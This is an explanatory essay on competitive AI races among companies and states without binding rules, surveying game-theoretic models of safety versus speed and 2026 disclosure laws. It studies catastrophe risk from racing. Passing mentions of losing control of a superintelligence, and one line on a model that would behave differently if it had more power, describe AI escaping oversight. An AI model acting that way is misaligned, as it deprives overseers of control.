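# What happens in an AI race when nobody chooses a policy

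## What an AI race is, and what it means to leave it to itself

An AI race is a competition among developers of artificial intelligence, and among the states behind them, to build more capable systems before their rivals do. The race is left to itself when no government or group of companies sets a binding limit on how fast developers may go, which is close to how things stand at the end of 2026. Each developer then picks its own speed and its own spending on safety while watching the others, and these separate choices together determine the pace of the field. Researchers disagree about whether the result is reckless or fairly cautious, and much of the disagreement is about what the competitors expect to gain by being first.

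A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop *frontier* AI systems, the most capable at a given time, including those a company uses only in-house. They are competing for commercial leadership. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a contest in which arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning the market but doesn't guarantee it. He also reports that people in the industry object to slowing down because a company that does so may hand leadership to a rival.

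The governments of the United States and China want more than market share. In its AI Action Plan, the American government expects the country with the largest AI industry to set world standards and gain both economically and militarily. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect such statements in *The AI Race Isn't Real* to criticize them.

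Fear may drive an AI race as much as ambition does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) work out how a state that puts its own survival first would reason about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Suppose American planners see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China builds one if they don't. If they think a Chinese superintelligence would be at least as bad as an uncontrolled one, they will build theirs despite the 10 percent risk to human survival.

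Developers such as the Chinese company DeepSeek trail the leaders and publish *open models*, which anyone may download and run. They can profit without being first, because users also care about price and reliability, as Arbel and Tokson point out, and because a follower can learn cheaply from the leader. One way to do so is *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

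An AI race can be purely between companies, between companies backed by states, or directly between states. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) saw all three in the simulation games they describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Races purely between companies arose especially when governments let companies act freely and ignored the risks.

### The basic terms

A *lead* is the number of months a follower needs to reach the capability that the leader has now. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the two at one moment, and it can grow while the lead stays the same. If the follower remains six months behind while progress doubles in speed, the gap doubles, because twice as much progress now happens in six months.

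Progress could speed up in this way through *automated AI research*, in which AI systems design, train and test better AI systems. For example, a model might propose an experiment, write the code for it and interpret the result. This would matter most during the *takeoff period*. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines this period as starting when AI fully automates coding and ending when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses 18 months as an example of how long the period would last at full speed, but says it is highly uncertain about the real figure.

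*Safety investment* is the compute (computing power) and staff that a developer devotes to making its systems safer instead of more capable, and the delay it accepts to do so. In Gan's baseline, for example, each company puts 5 percent of its compute into safety research. When racing, it puts 50 percent into capability research and uses the remaining 45 percent to serve customers.

*Hazard* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month, sustained for a year, gives about an 11 percent probability of catastrophe. The total is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened in the earlier months.

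An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. Drivers who all keep to the right are in equilibrium, and so are drivers who all keep to the left. A situation can therefore have more than one equilibrium, and people may not end up in the one they would prefer.

### Two games that a race might resemble

Suppose companies A and B each choose between taking care and cutting corners. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each cell.

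| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

As it stands, this is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If B takes care, A gets 4 by cutting corners and only 3 by taking care. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 by cutting corners too and 0 by taking care. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both cut corners and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had taken care. A promise to take care does not help, since either company gains by breaking it.

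If both 4s are changed to 2s, a company that cuts corners alone still gets ahead of its rival, but it ends up worse off than under joint care because it is also exposed to the accident it has made more likely. This is an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Care is A's best reply to care (3 against 2), and cutting corners is still its best reply to cutting corners (1 against 0). Both outcomes are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. If A believes B will take care with probability *p*, A's average payoff is 3*p* from care and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from cutting corners, so care is the better choice when *p* exceeds one half.

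Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between states to superintelligence is an assurance game, because the race could bring war, loss of control, or a concentration of power that ends democracy at home. In their example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, joint racing 1 and restraint alone 0. With those values, restraint is the better choice if the other side's chance of restraint is above one in nine, which fits their claim that inspection could work even if it were far from perfect. But this result depends heavily on the 10 and the 2. A government that thinks it can win safely, and values victory above joint restraint, faces a prisoner's dilemma instead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reconstructs the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It then disputes that case, partly by arguing that racing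 makes the opponent more likely to race.

The answer may also differ by activity. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI systems, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That seems plausible for companies, because a better model takes customers from a rival, while a testing routine that every company adopts need not take customers from any of them.

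An AI race may also be no dilemma at all. In the simplified race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player earns 2.4 in a round for being unsafe against a safe rival, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe against an unsafe rival. Two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, so neither has a reason to want mutual restraint. Game theorists call this pattern *deadlock*. The risk of disaster, which builds up as a player acts unsafely, changes this. Over a whole game, two consistently safe players can expect 59 each, while two consistently unsafe players can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of escaping the disaster. Joint safety is therefore better for both once the risk passes about 13 percent, although being unsafe still earns more in each round. The kind of game thus depends partly on how dangerous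 the technology is, and the competitors themselves disagree about that.

The classification affects which remedies can work. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) left open whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem at all, but observed that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, also called an assurance game, it can be enough for the rivals to see what the other is doing, whereas a one-off prisoner's dilemma requires a change to the payoffs.

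### What counts as a governance choice

Here, a deliberate governance choice means a binding rule, set by a government or by an enforceable agreement among companies, that either limits the speed of development or sets a level of safety that developers must reach. AI Futures Project proposes examples of both. One proposal would limit speed by requiring companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Another would set a level of safety by having independent assessors estimate the danger from each company's work and forbidding the company to exceed a limit, such as a 1 percent risk per month of human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

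A pledge that a company can withdraw does not count as a policy here. Neither does a pause that one company imposes on itself, or the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary and, as Gan notes, does not address speed. A government may decide to stay out, but that decision still belongs to the default because it lets developers set the pace. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this default "Light-Touch" and compare it with three alternatives: a worldwide halt, a project run by the US government, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's work. They consider Light-Touch extremely unsafe.

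An AI race with export controls is still a race left to itself, though it is an awkward case. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent such chips through data centers abroad. These rules are binding and may slow a follower, but they don't limit the leaders, so they affect who is ahead more than how fast the frontier moves.

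### The laws in force at the end of 2026

Most laws that now apply to frontier developers require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and also requires independent audits of compliance.

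New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), companies must report critical incidents within 72 hours, publish a report before each new model, and summarize every three months the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a violation costs a company with the heavier duties at most 0.6 percent of a year's revenue. The main duties described in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* do not include a ban on building or releasing a dangerous model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*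 (2026) explains that amendments the governor signed in March 2026 brought the Act into line with California's law.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, report incidents, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and a developer that refuses faces a fine. These rules come close to setting a level of safety, and on a strict reading they are a governance choice. But the Act does not specify how much risk is too much, and the power to withdraw a model covers only the European market, so a company can keep developing elsewhere.

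| Law | Status | Limit on speed | Level of safety | Reports and audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | None | Duty to reduce systemic risk, with no figure | Testing and incident reports |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | Company's own framework | Reports |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | None | Company's own framework | Reports |
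| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | None | Company's own framework | Reports and independent audits |

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and one of its two sponsors is rewriting it so that it would not override stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. These requirements would give the government more information about automated AI research without slowing it.

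### Four views of where the race leads

With so few binding limits, the outcome depends largely on the payoffs. Many writers think the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma and expect competition to reduce safety. According to Gan's summary, an early model of this kind by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) shows how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

An opposing view is that shared danger restrains rivals, since a catastrophe would ruin the winner too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that face a common risk of disaster. According to Gan, they find that perpetual racing can continue when the risk is low but not when it is high, though hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing down so that safety work can keep up.

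Arbel and Tokson question whether the prize, the 4 in the table, exists. They argue that AI development has no finish line and that knowledge leaks to competitors too quickly for any lead to win something lasting. They still worry that governments and companies that believe in the race may cut corners for a prize that does not exist.

The remaining view drops the table's assumption that the players are evenly matched. A company six months ahead could pause for three months to test and repair its systems and still be ahead, so a careful leader can use its lead for safety. AI Futures Project applies this reasoning to countries and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. But it wants the government to impose the slowdown on American companies, and a company that slows down voluntarily has to rely on its own estimate of how far behind the others are.

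## The view that competition drives safety down

How much safety a company can maintain without losing a race depends on how far ahead it is and how much risk its rivals would accept to overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of this problem. The model appeared in a journal in 2016, and researchers still build on it.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. The other teams' safety levels don't affect the risk of disaster, because those teams never finish.

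A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or *enmity*, measures how much the team minds losing. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when *e* = 1.

The score is capability minus safety, so both have the same unit. A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team could gain by giving up every precaution. If full precautions would delay a company by ten months, a lead of 0.2 would be two months.

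### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose company A has capability 0.8, company B has 0.6, and both know this. A's lead, *D*, is 0.2. If A chooses safety *s*, B can win only by choosing a safety slightly below *s* − *D*, because it has to make up for its lower capability. B then has two options:

- If B undercuts A, B's AI works with a probability just under *s* − *D*, so B can expect about *s* − *D*.
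- If B accepts defeat, A's AI works with probability *s*, so B can expect (1 − *e*)*s*.

Undercutting is worthwhile when *s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently when *s* > *D*/*e*. A can therefore choose any safety up to *D*/*e* and still win. Going lower would only reduce its own chance of success, so A chooses *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

With enmity at 1, A's lead of 0.2 lets it choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With enmity at 0.5, A chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If A chose 0.6 in the second case, B could win with a safety level just under 0.4. B would do so, because its expected payoff would be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 from losing. When A chooses 0.4, B's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it wins or loses, so it gains nothing by lowering its safety to win.

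Anything that makes losing less painful therefore raises safety, as a bigger lead would. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by all the competitors to give away part of any enormous profits. If they pledge half, to causes that each of them values as much as its own profits, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.5, and A's safety doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 with the same lead. Bova et al. acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it and break its promise.

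### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues treat each team's capability as a random number, with every value in a range equally likely, so the lead varies from race to race. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the capabilities of *n* teams divide it into *n* + 1 pieces with the same average length. The gap between the top two teams is one of these pieces, so the average lead is 1/(*n* + 1). With enmity at 1, the winner's safety equals its lead, so the average chance of disaster is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. The paper's general formula gives the same figures.

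That calculation assumes that every team knows every other team's capability. The paper also has formulas for teams that know less, and they give these chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
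| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. With two teams and enmity at 1, a team that doesn't know where it stands raises its chance of winning by one percentage point if it cuts its safety by 0.01. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the half of races it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety of 0.5. With enmity at 0.5, winning matters half as much, and neither team cuts its safety at all. Once teams know each other's capabilities, a leader that is barely ahead knows its lead is small and cuts its safety to almost nothing to stay ahead.

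A team may not know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues argue that AI researchers were in roughly this position at the time of the paper, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

More knowledge can also make a race safer. With enmity at 0.5, a race in which everything is public is safer than one in which each team knows only its own capability. A leader that can see it is ahead by 0.5 or more chooses complete safety, and a quarter of races between two teams have a lead that large. A leader that knew only its own capability would have to allow for a close rival, even if there wasn't one.

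These results are about knowing how capable a rival is. They don't contradict the earlier point that inspection can help in an assurance game, because inspectors there would check whether a rival is taking care.

The danger also depends on how much a team can gain by cutting corners. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, skill decides more races, and the chance of disaster for two teams with enmity 1 and public capabilities falls from 67 to 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research toward approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage, though they think the technology itself largely determines how much advantage it brings.

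### Precautions that pay for themselves

The model assumes that every precaution puts a developer at a disadvantage. This is an obvious weakness, because customers don't want a system that deletes their files or leaks their data. One participant in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper, objected that developers will want at least some kinds of safety because their systems have to be effective in the real world.

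The objection can change the numbers a great deal. Suppose that precautions up to a level of 0.5 improve the product so much that they don't slow development. B then gains nothing by going below 0.5. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity at 1, A can choose a safety of 0.7 and still win, because B would have to go below 0.5 to beat it. The chance of disaster drops from 80 to 30 percent.

This helps in practice only if the precautions that sell a product are also the ones that prevent a catastrophe. A customer will notice deleted files right away, but may never notice that a model would behave differently if it had more power. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe make a similar concession about weapons in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). The design that gives a state the greatest advantage may also be the safest in some respects, but they expect advantage and safety to still conflict in others.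 The pessimistic view can still be defended as the narrower claim that some of the most important precautions put whoever takes them at a competitive disadvantage. But its defenders then have to give up the most alarming percentages, which assume that all precautions do.

### Why more rivals may mean less care

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, use a budget instead of a score. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people do. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. They find that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

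An invented example shows where the pressure could come from. Suppose a firm's chance of being first equals its share of the industry's spending on speed. A firm without rivals is certain to be first and can't improve on that by spending more. If one of two equal firms spends 10 percent more on speed, its chance rises from 50 to 52.4 percent, an improvement of about a twentieth. If one of five equal firms does so, its chance rises from 20 to 21.6 percent, an improvement of about a thirteenth. The firm with more rivals gains more in proportion to the chance it already had. Proportional gains are the relevant ones if a firm's carelessness does harm only when the firm wins, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because a firm that usually loses will probably never finish its AI and so has little reason to worry about its safety.

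One of the three economists, Polborn, had reached a different conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). His model assumes that the most reckless developer sets the danger for everyone, whether or not it wins. A single developer is then the safest arrangement and two rivals are the most dangerous, at least when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. Adding rivals beyond two makes everyone more careful. In the invented example, a firm that goes ten percent faster raises its chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points if it has one rival, but by only 1.6 points if it has four. If the extra danger to the firm is the same in both cases, the firm with four rivals gains less by speeding up.

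The effect of another competitor depends on how a catastrophe would happen. A crowded race is worse if the catastrophe would come from whichever firm reaches AGI first, but a race between two firms may be worse if any developer's system could cause it. Both possibilities seem plausible for AI, where several companies run powerful systems at the same time and expect special rewards for being first.

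Polborn's assumption also implies that all developers end up equally reckless, even in an industry made up mostly of careful companies. A developer that is more careful than the most reckless one can relax its precautions and improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger, because the most reckless developer already determines how great the danger is. The developer that most wants to win therefore determines how reckless they all become.

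Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams usually add to the danger, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win if it has many rivals. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 and enmity is 0.5, their formula gives a 4.7 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 4.0 percent for five.

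### Racing at a loss

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms keep racing once the market exceeds a critical size, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

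Polborn's model lets us quantify this reasoning. Suppose two developers each lose 1 in a catastrophe, and the winner gains 0.1. Each chooses how bold to be, and each extra step of boldness adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that a small advantage matters a lot, so that a developer 5 percent bolder than its rival wins 62 percent of the time. In the safest equilibrium, both accept a risk of about 19 percent.

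Each developer can then expect −0.15, because the 19 percent risk subtracts 0.19 and a half chance of the prize, if they survive, adds only 0.04. Both would get 0 if neither raced. But a developer that quit while its rival carried on as before would still face the 19 percent risk and would have no chance of the prize. It could then expect −0.19, which is worse than −0.15, so it stays in the race. Quitting would compare better if the rival slowed down in response.

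The risk in this example depends mostly on how decisive a small advantage is. If a developer 5 percent bolder than its rival won only 51 percent of the time, the risk in the safest equilibrium would be about 2 percent. Polborn shows that developers will abandon all restraint if a technical advantage is decisive enough, however little they value winning. He sees the history of the atomic bomb as a case of people accepting such tradeoffs. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk destroying humanity by igniting the atmosphere or the oceans. He went ahead after calculations put the chance slightly below three in a million, a precision that Polborn calls fantasy.

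*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats deploying AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or postpone. It identifies a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which firms deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss, and argues that this region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. The damage makes deployment less valuable, but a firm that expects its rival to deploy anyway can't escape the damage by waiting.

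This result depends heavily on how bad it is to come second. The paper assumes that followers get little or nothing, and at one point describes their fate as certain doom, which corresponds to an enmity close to 1. A company whose rival wins the AI market may lose a lot of money, but its managers and shareholders still live in a world with working AI. The assumption is more plausible for hostile states. The research organization RAND concludes from its own race model that incentives will favor acceleration until there are ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. It also cautions that the model leaves out much of the complexity of the present race.

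If AI companies are racing even though it leaves them worse off, that would explain why some of their heads warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology, as Bueno de Mesquita argues in the Harris School of Public Policy article. A common rule would remove the pressure on a firm to sacrifice safety, so the firm may want the rule even though it won't slow down alone. This account is coherent, but the same behavior could come from a wish for good publicity or for rules that burden smaller rivals. Public calls for regulation are therefore weak evidence that companies expect racing to leave them worse off.

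### What extra resources do

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the same critical market size. Below that size, where reaching AGI is still worth something to the winner, more resources make AGI less likely to end in doom once it arrives, while above it they make that outcome more likely.

Dziuda explains the first case by saying that firms with few competitors and ample support can pursue both safety and new capabilities. A shortage of computing power could then make AI more dangerous, because firms would cut back on safety to maintain their speed. In a crowded market, extra computing power would instead intensify the race.

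This means we can't tell just from the enormous sums now going into AI whether a race without binding rules is becoming more or less dangerous. Knowing whether the industry is above or below the critical size would help, but that depends on the value of being first and the damage from a catastrophe, and nobody has reliable figures for either. The safety gain in a small market is also limited to the danger at the moment AGI arrives, and an earlier arrival leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

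### Choices that rivals can revise

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety only once. Real companies can reconsider with every new AI system, and a company that sees a rival being careful might decide to be careful too.

Armstrong and colleagues describe the single choice as the end point of a gradual process, which they call a ratchet. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, suppose A and B both begin with complete safety. A is winning, and B can expect 0.5. B can overtake A by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which raises what it can expect to almost 0.8. A then retakes the lead by cutting its own safety slightly. B cuts a little more, and A responds again. Each cut gives up little safety and wins the race, so the cuts continue until A's safety has fallen to 0.4 and B's to 0.2, where B no longer gains from another cut.

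But A and B look only one step ahead. If B expected A to respond, it might see that its first cut would gain it nothing and leave both of them less safe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms continuously choose a speed, from a complete pause to full speed, and can anticipate each other's responses. Restraint then becomes possible in some circumstances, and the more hopeful view of the race starts from this result. Perpetual racing can still be an equilibrium, however, when the danger grows in proportion to how far AI has outrun safety research, even if that research advances almost as fast as the firms' top speed.

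The freedom to wait can even make competitors too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms deploy an AI system whose safety is uncertain. If being first brings a large advantage, they deploy too early. But a firm may also wait to learn from its rivals' deployments, and then too few firms deploy. Early deployment becomes more likely as the rivals' technologies become more alike. This is worrying for frontier AI, since the leading companies use broadly similar methods.

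### When a follower catches up

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead always makes a race safer until the leader is completely safe. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, tests this idea in a setting where using more AI makes people richer and also raises the chance of extinction. As people get richer, they have less to gain from winning and more to lose by dying, so they eventually stop racing. A leader that is far enough ahead chooses the same amount of AI as a planner who cares about everyone's welfare.

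In one of Currie's examples, the loser consumes 30 percent less than the winner, and the leader has only half the lead it would need to match the planner's choice. The leader then uses more than three times as much AI as the planner would, and the chance of survival is 25 percent instead of 67 percent. Even the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a 55-fold rise in consumption, which suggests that the exact figures depend heavily on how much risk the model assumes people would accept for money.

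Stafford and colleagues question whether a bigger lead is always safer. Their unpublished draft describes two states whose technical knowledge grows over time, partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. If it deploys, it can choose a powerful version or a weaker one that it knows to be safer. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike.

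What happens when the follower catches up depends on how hostile the states are and how far behind the follower was:

| Enmity | Position of the follower | What it does while behind | Shared risk if it catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Near or far | Avoids the risky technology | Rises |
| High | Far behind | Avoids it, since it has little chance of winning | Rises |
| High | Close behind | Cuts corners to gamble on winning | Falls |

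Stafford and colleagues compare the follower to a runner near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck can win honestly and have a lot to lose if they are caught cheating. A runner who is far behind gives up. A runner who is slightly behind, and can win only by taking a shortcut, is the most tempted to take one.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader reduces its safety because the follower is willing to cut corners, but the follower never wins. Here the follower can deploy a dangerous system itself. The leader may then hurry too, partly to prevent the follower from deploying something worse. A leader that considers itself more responsible than the follower could come to see its own haste as a safety measure.

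Policies that hold a follower back could therefore have opposite effects. American restrictions on chip sales to China might reduce the shared risk if they leave Chinese developers too far behind to compete. They might increase it if the rivalry is very hostile and Chinese developers stay close enough to gamble. Enmity is the only factor in the draft that never reduces the danger when it rises. Stafford and colleagues think that Britain would be unlikely to take risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might.

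They also find that better safety techniques can increase the total risk. If a powerful but risky version of a technology becomes somewhat safer, a state that had been using a weaker version may switch to it. Economists call this *risk compensation*. It is less of a problem between bitter enemies, because they may already be using the most dangerous version. In that case they have no riskier version to switch to, so a safety improvement reduces the risk directly. States on better terms need a larger improvement before the total risk starts to fall.

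## How fast competing developers would go

A developer can make AI more dangerous just by moving faster, even if it keeps all its precautions, because each new capability then arrives before safety researchers have had time to prepare for it. Gan isolates this effect with a model in which companies can't change how much of their compute goes to safety research. They choose only how to divide the rest between capability research and customers. With his illustrative numbers, three racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months. A common rule that suited all three would stretch it to 69 months.

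### How speed creates danger

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. Each company's compute doubles every six months whatever the company does. Stronger AI is also better at research, so the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. But extra compute has diminishing returns, so a company has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace. At full speed, the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3.

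A company that does less research still benefits from the growth in compute, so it loses less time than one might expect. If it puts a share *x* of its compute into capability research, its takeoff period lasts *T* months, where

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*)

A share of 50 percent gives 18 months, and a share of 25 percent gives only 22.

Keeping a powerful model in use carries some risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk because nobody knows its properties yet. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. A delay therefore exposes a company to its current models for longer, but it also gives people time to learn more about controlling stronger models before they arrive.

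Gan calls the net benefit the *value of a month*. It is how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard over the takeoff period. At full speed the total hazard is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If every company took a month longer, the total would fall by 0.083, so the value of a month is 8.3 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to about 73 percent.

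The benefit of delay depends entirely on safety research making progress. Without that progress, a delay would only add exposure, and companies would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### When another month of delay pays

Each company in the model has a business that is worth something wherever the company finishes in the race, plus a chance of winning a prize for commercial leadership. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys both for everyone. A company a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third when all three are level.

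Suppose a common rule makes all three companies arrive a month later. Their odds of winning don't change, because the delay is the same for all of them. Each company loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff, since Gan assumes that money is worth that much less for every month it is late. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.25 percent.

Now suppose that one company decides alone whether to wait, and that a lottery awards the prize, so speed doesn't help to win it. The company still loses 0.25 percent by waiting. But the hazard falls by only a third as much as it would if all three waited, because the other two carry on. The value of a month must therefore be three times as high, or 0.75 percent, before the company will wait. Its rivals would also be safer if it waited, but it ignores their benefit, an omission called the *hazard externality*.

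In a real contest, waiting also lowers the company's chance of winning from 33.3 to 31.7 percent, or by about a twentieth. The prize makes up half of what the company can expect, so the delay reduces the company's expected total by another 2.5 percent, for a combined loss of 2.75 percent. Since the company's own delay achieves only a third of the value of a month, that value must be at least three times the loss, or 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3.

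The same reasoning works for any number of companies *N*. Let *r* be the monthly discount rate, *k* the proportional gain in odds from a month's head start, and *p* the prize's share of everything the companies together stand to gain. A company accepts another month of delay if the value of that month is at least:

- *r* under a common rule
- *Nr* if companies decide separately but speed wins no prize
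- *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p* in a race

With three companies, *r* at 0.25 percent, *k* at 7.5 percent and *p* at one half, the last line gives 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent.

### How much faster the race is

As companies slow down, the value of a further month falls, so they slow down until it reaches the level they require. Gan calculates where they end up:

| | Required value of a month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
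|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Common rule** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Three companies, speed wins no prize** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Two racing companies** | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| **Three racing companies** | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Four racing companies** | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

If compute keeps doubling every six months, companies will have about 2,900 times as much after 69 months, and even 0.06 percent of that is more than all the compute they started with. This continued growth is one of the less believable parts of the model. Gan leaves revenue out of the companies' goals, and investors might not pay for so much compute at companies whose models were improving very slowly. A more modest rule, which could delay arrival by at most 12 months, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

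A fifth company changes nothing in the table, because four companies already put everything except their safety share into research. Gan assumes that a given speed is equally dangerous however many companies share it, so extra companies do harm only by making everyone go faster. If each company instead adds its own danger, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total danger still rises with every company up to five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that fragmentation makes a race more dangerous, although their firms divide a fixed pool of resources, while Gan's each bring their own.

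The contest seems to account for most of the danger. Removing the prize for speed lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove. The contest's share is smaller if Gan first makes each company count all the harm its own research does. That step lowers the chance to 33 percent, and removing the contest then takes away the remaining 27 points. The contest and the hazard externality reinforce each other, because a company that counts a third of the harm gives every advantage of speed three times the weight. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains about 65 percent of the 69-point reduction.

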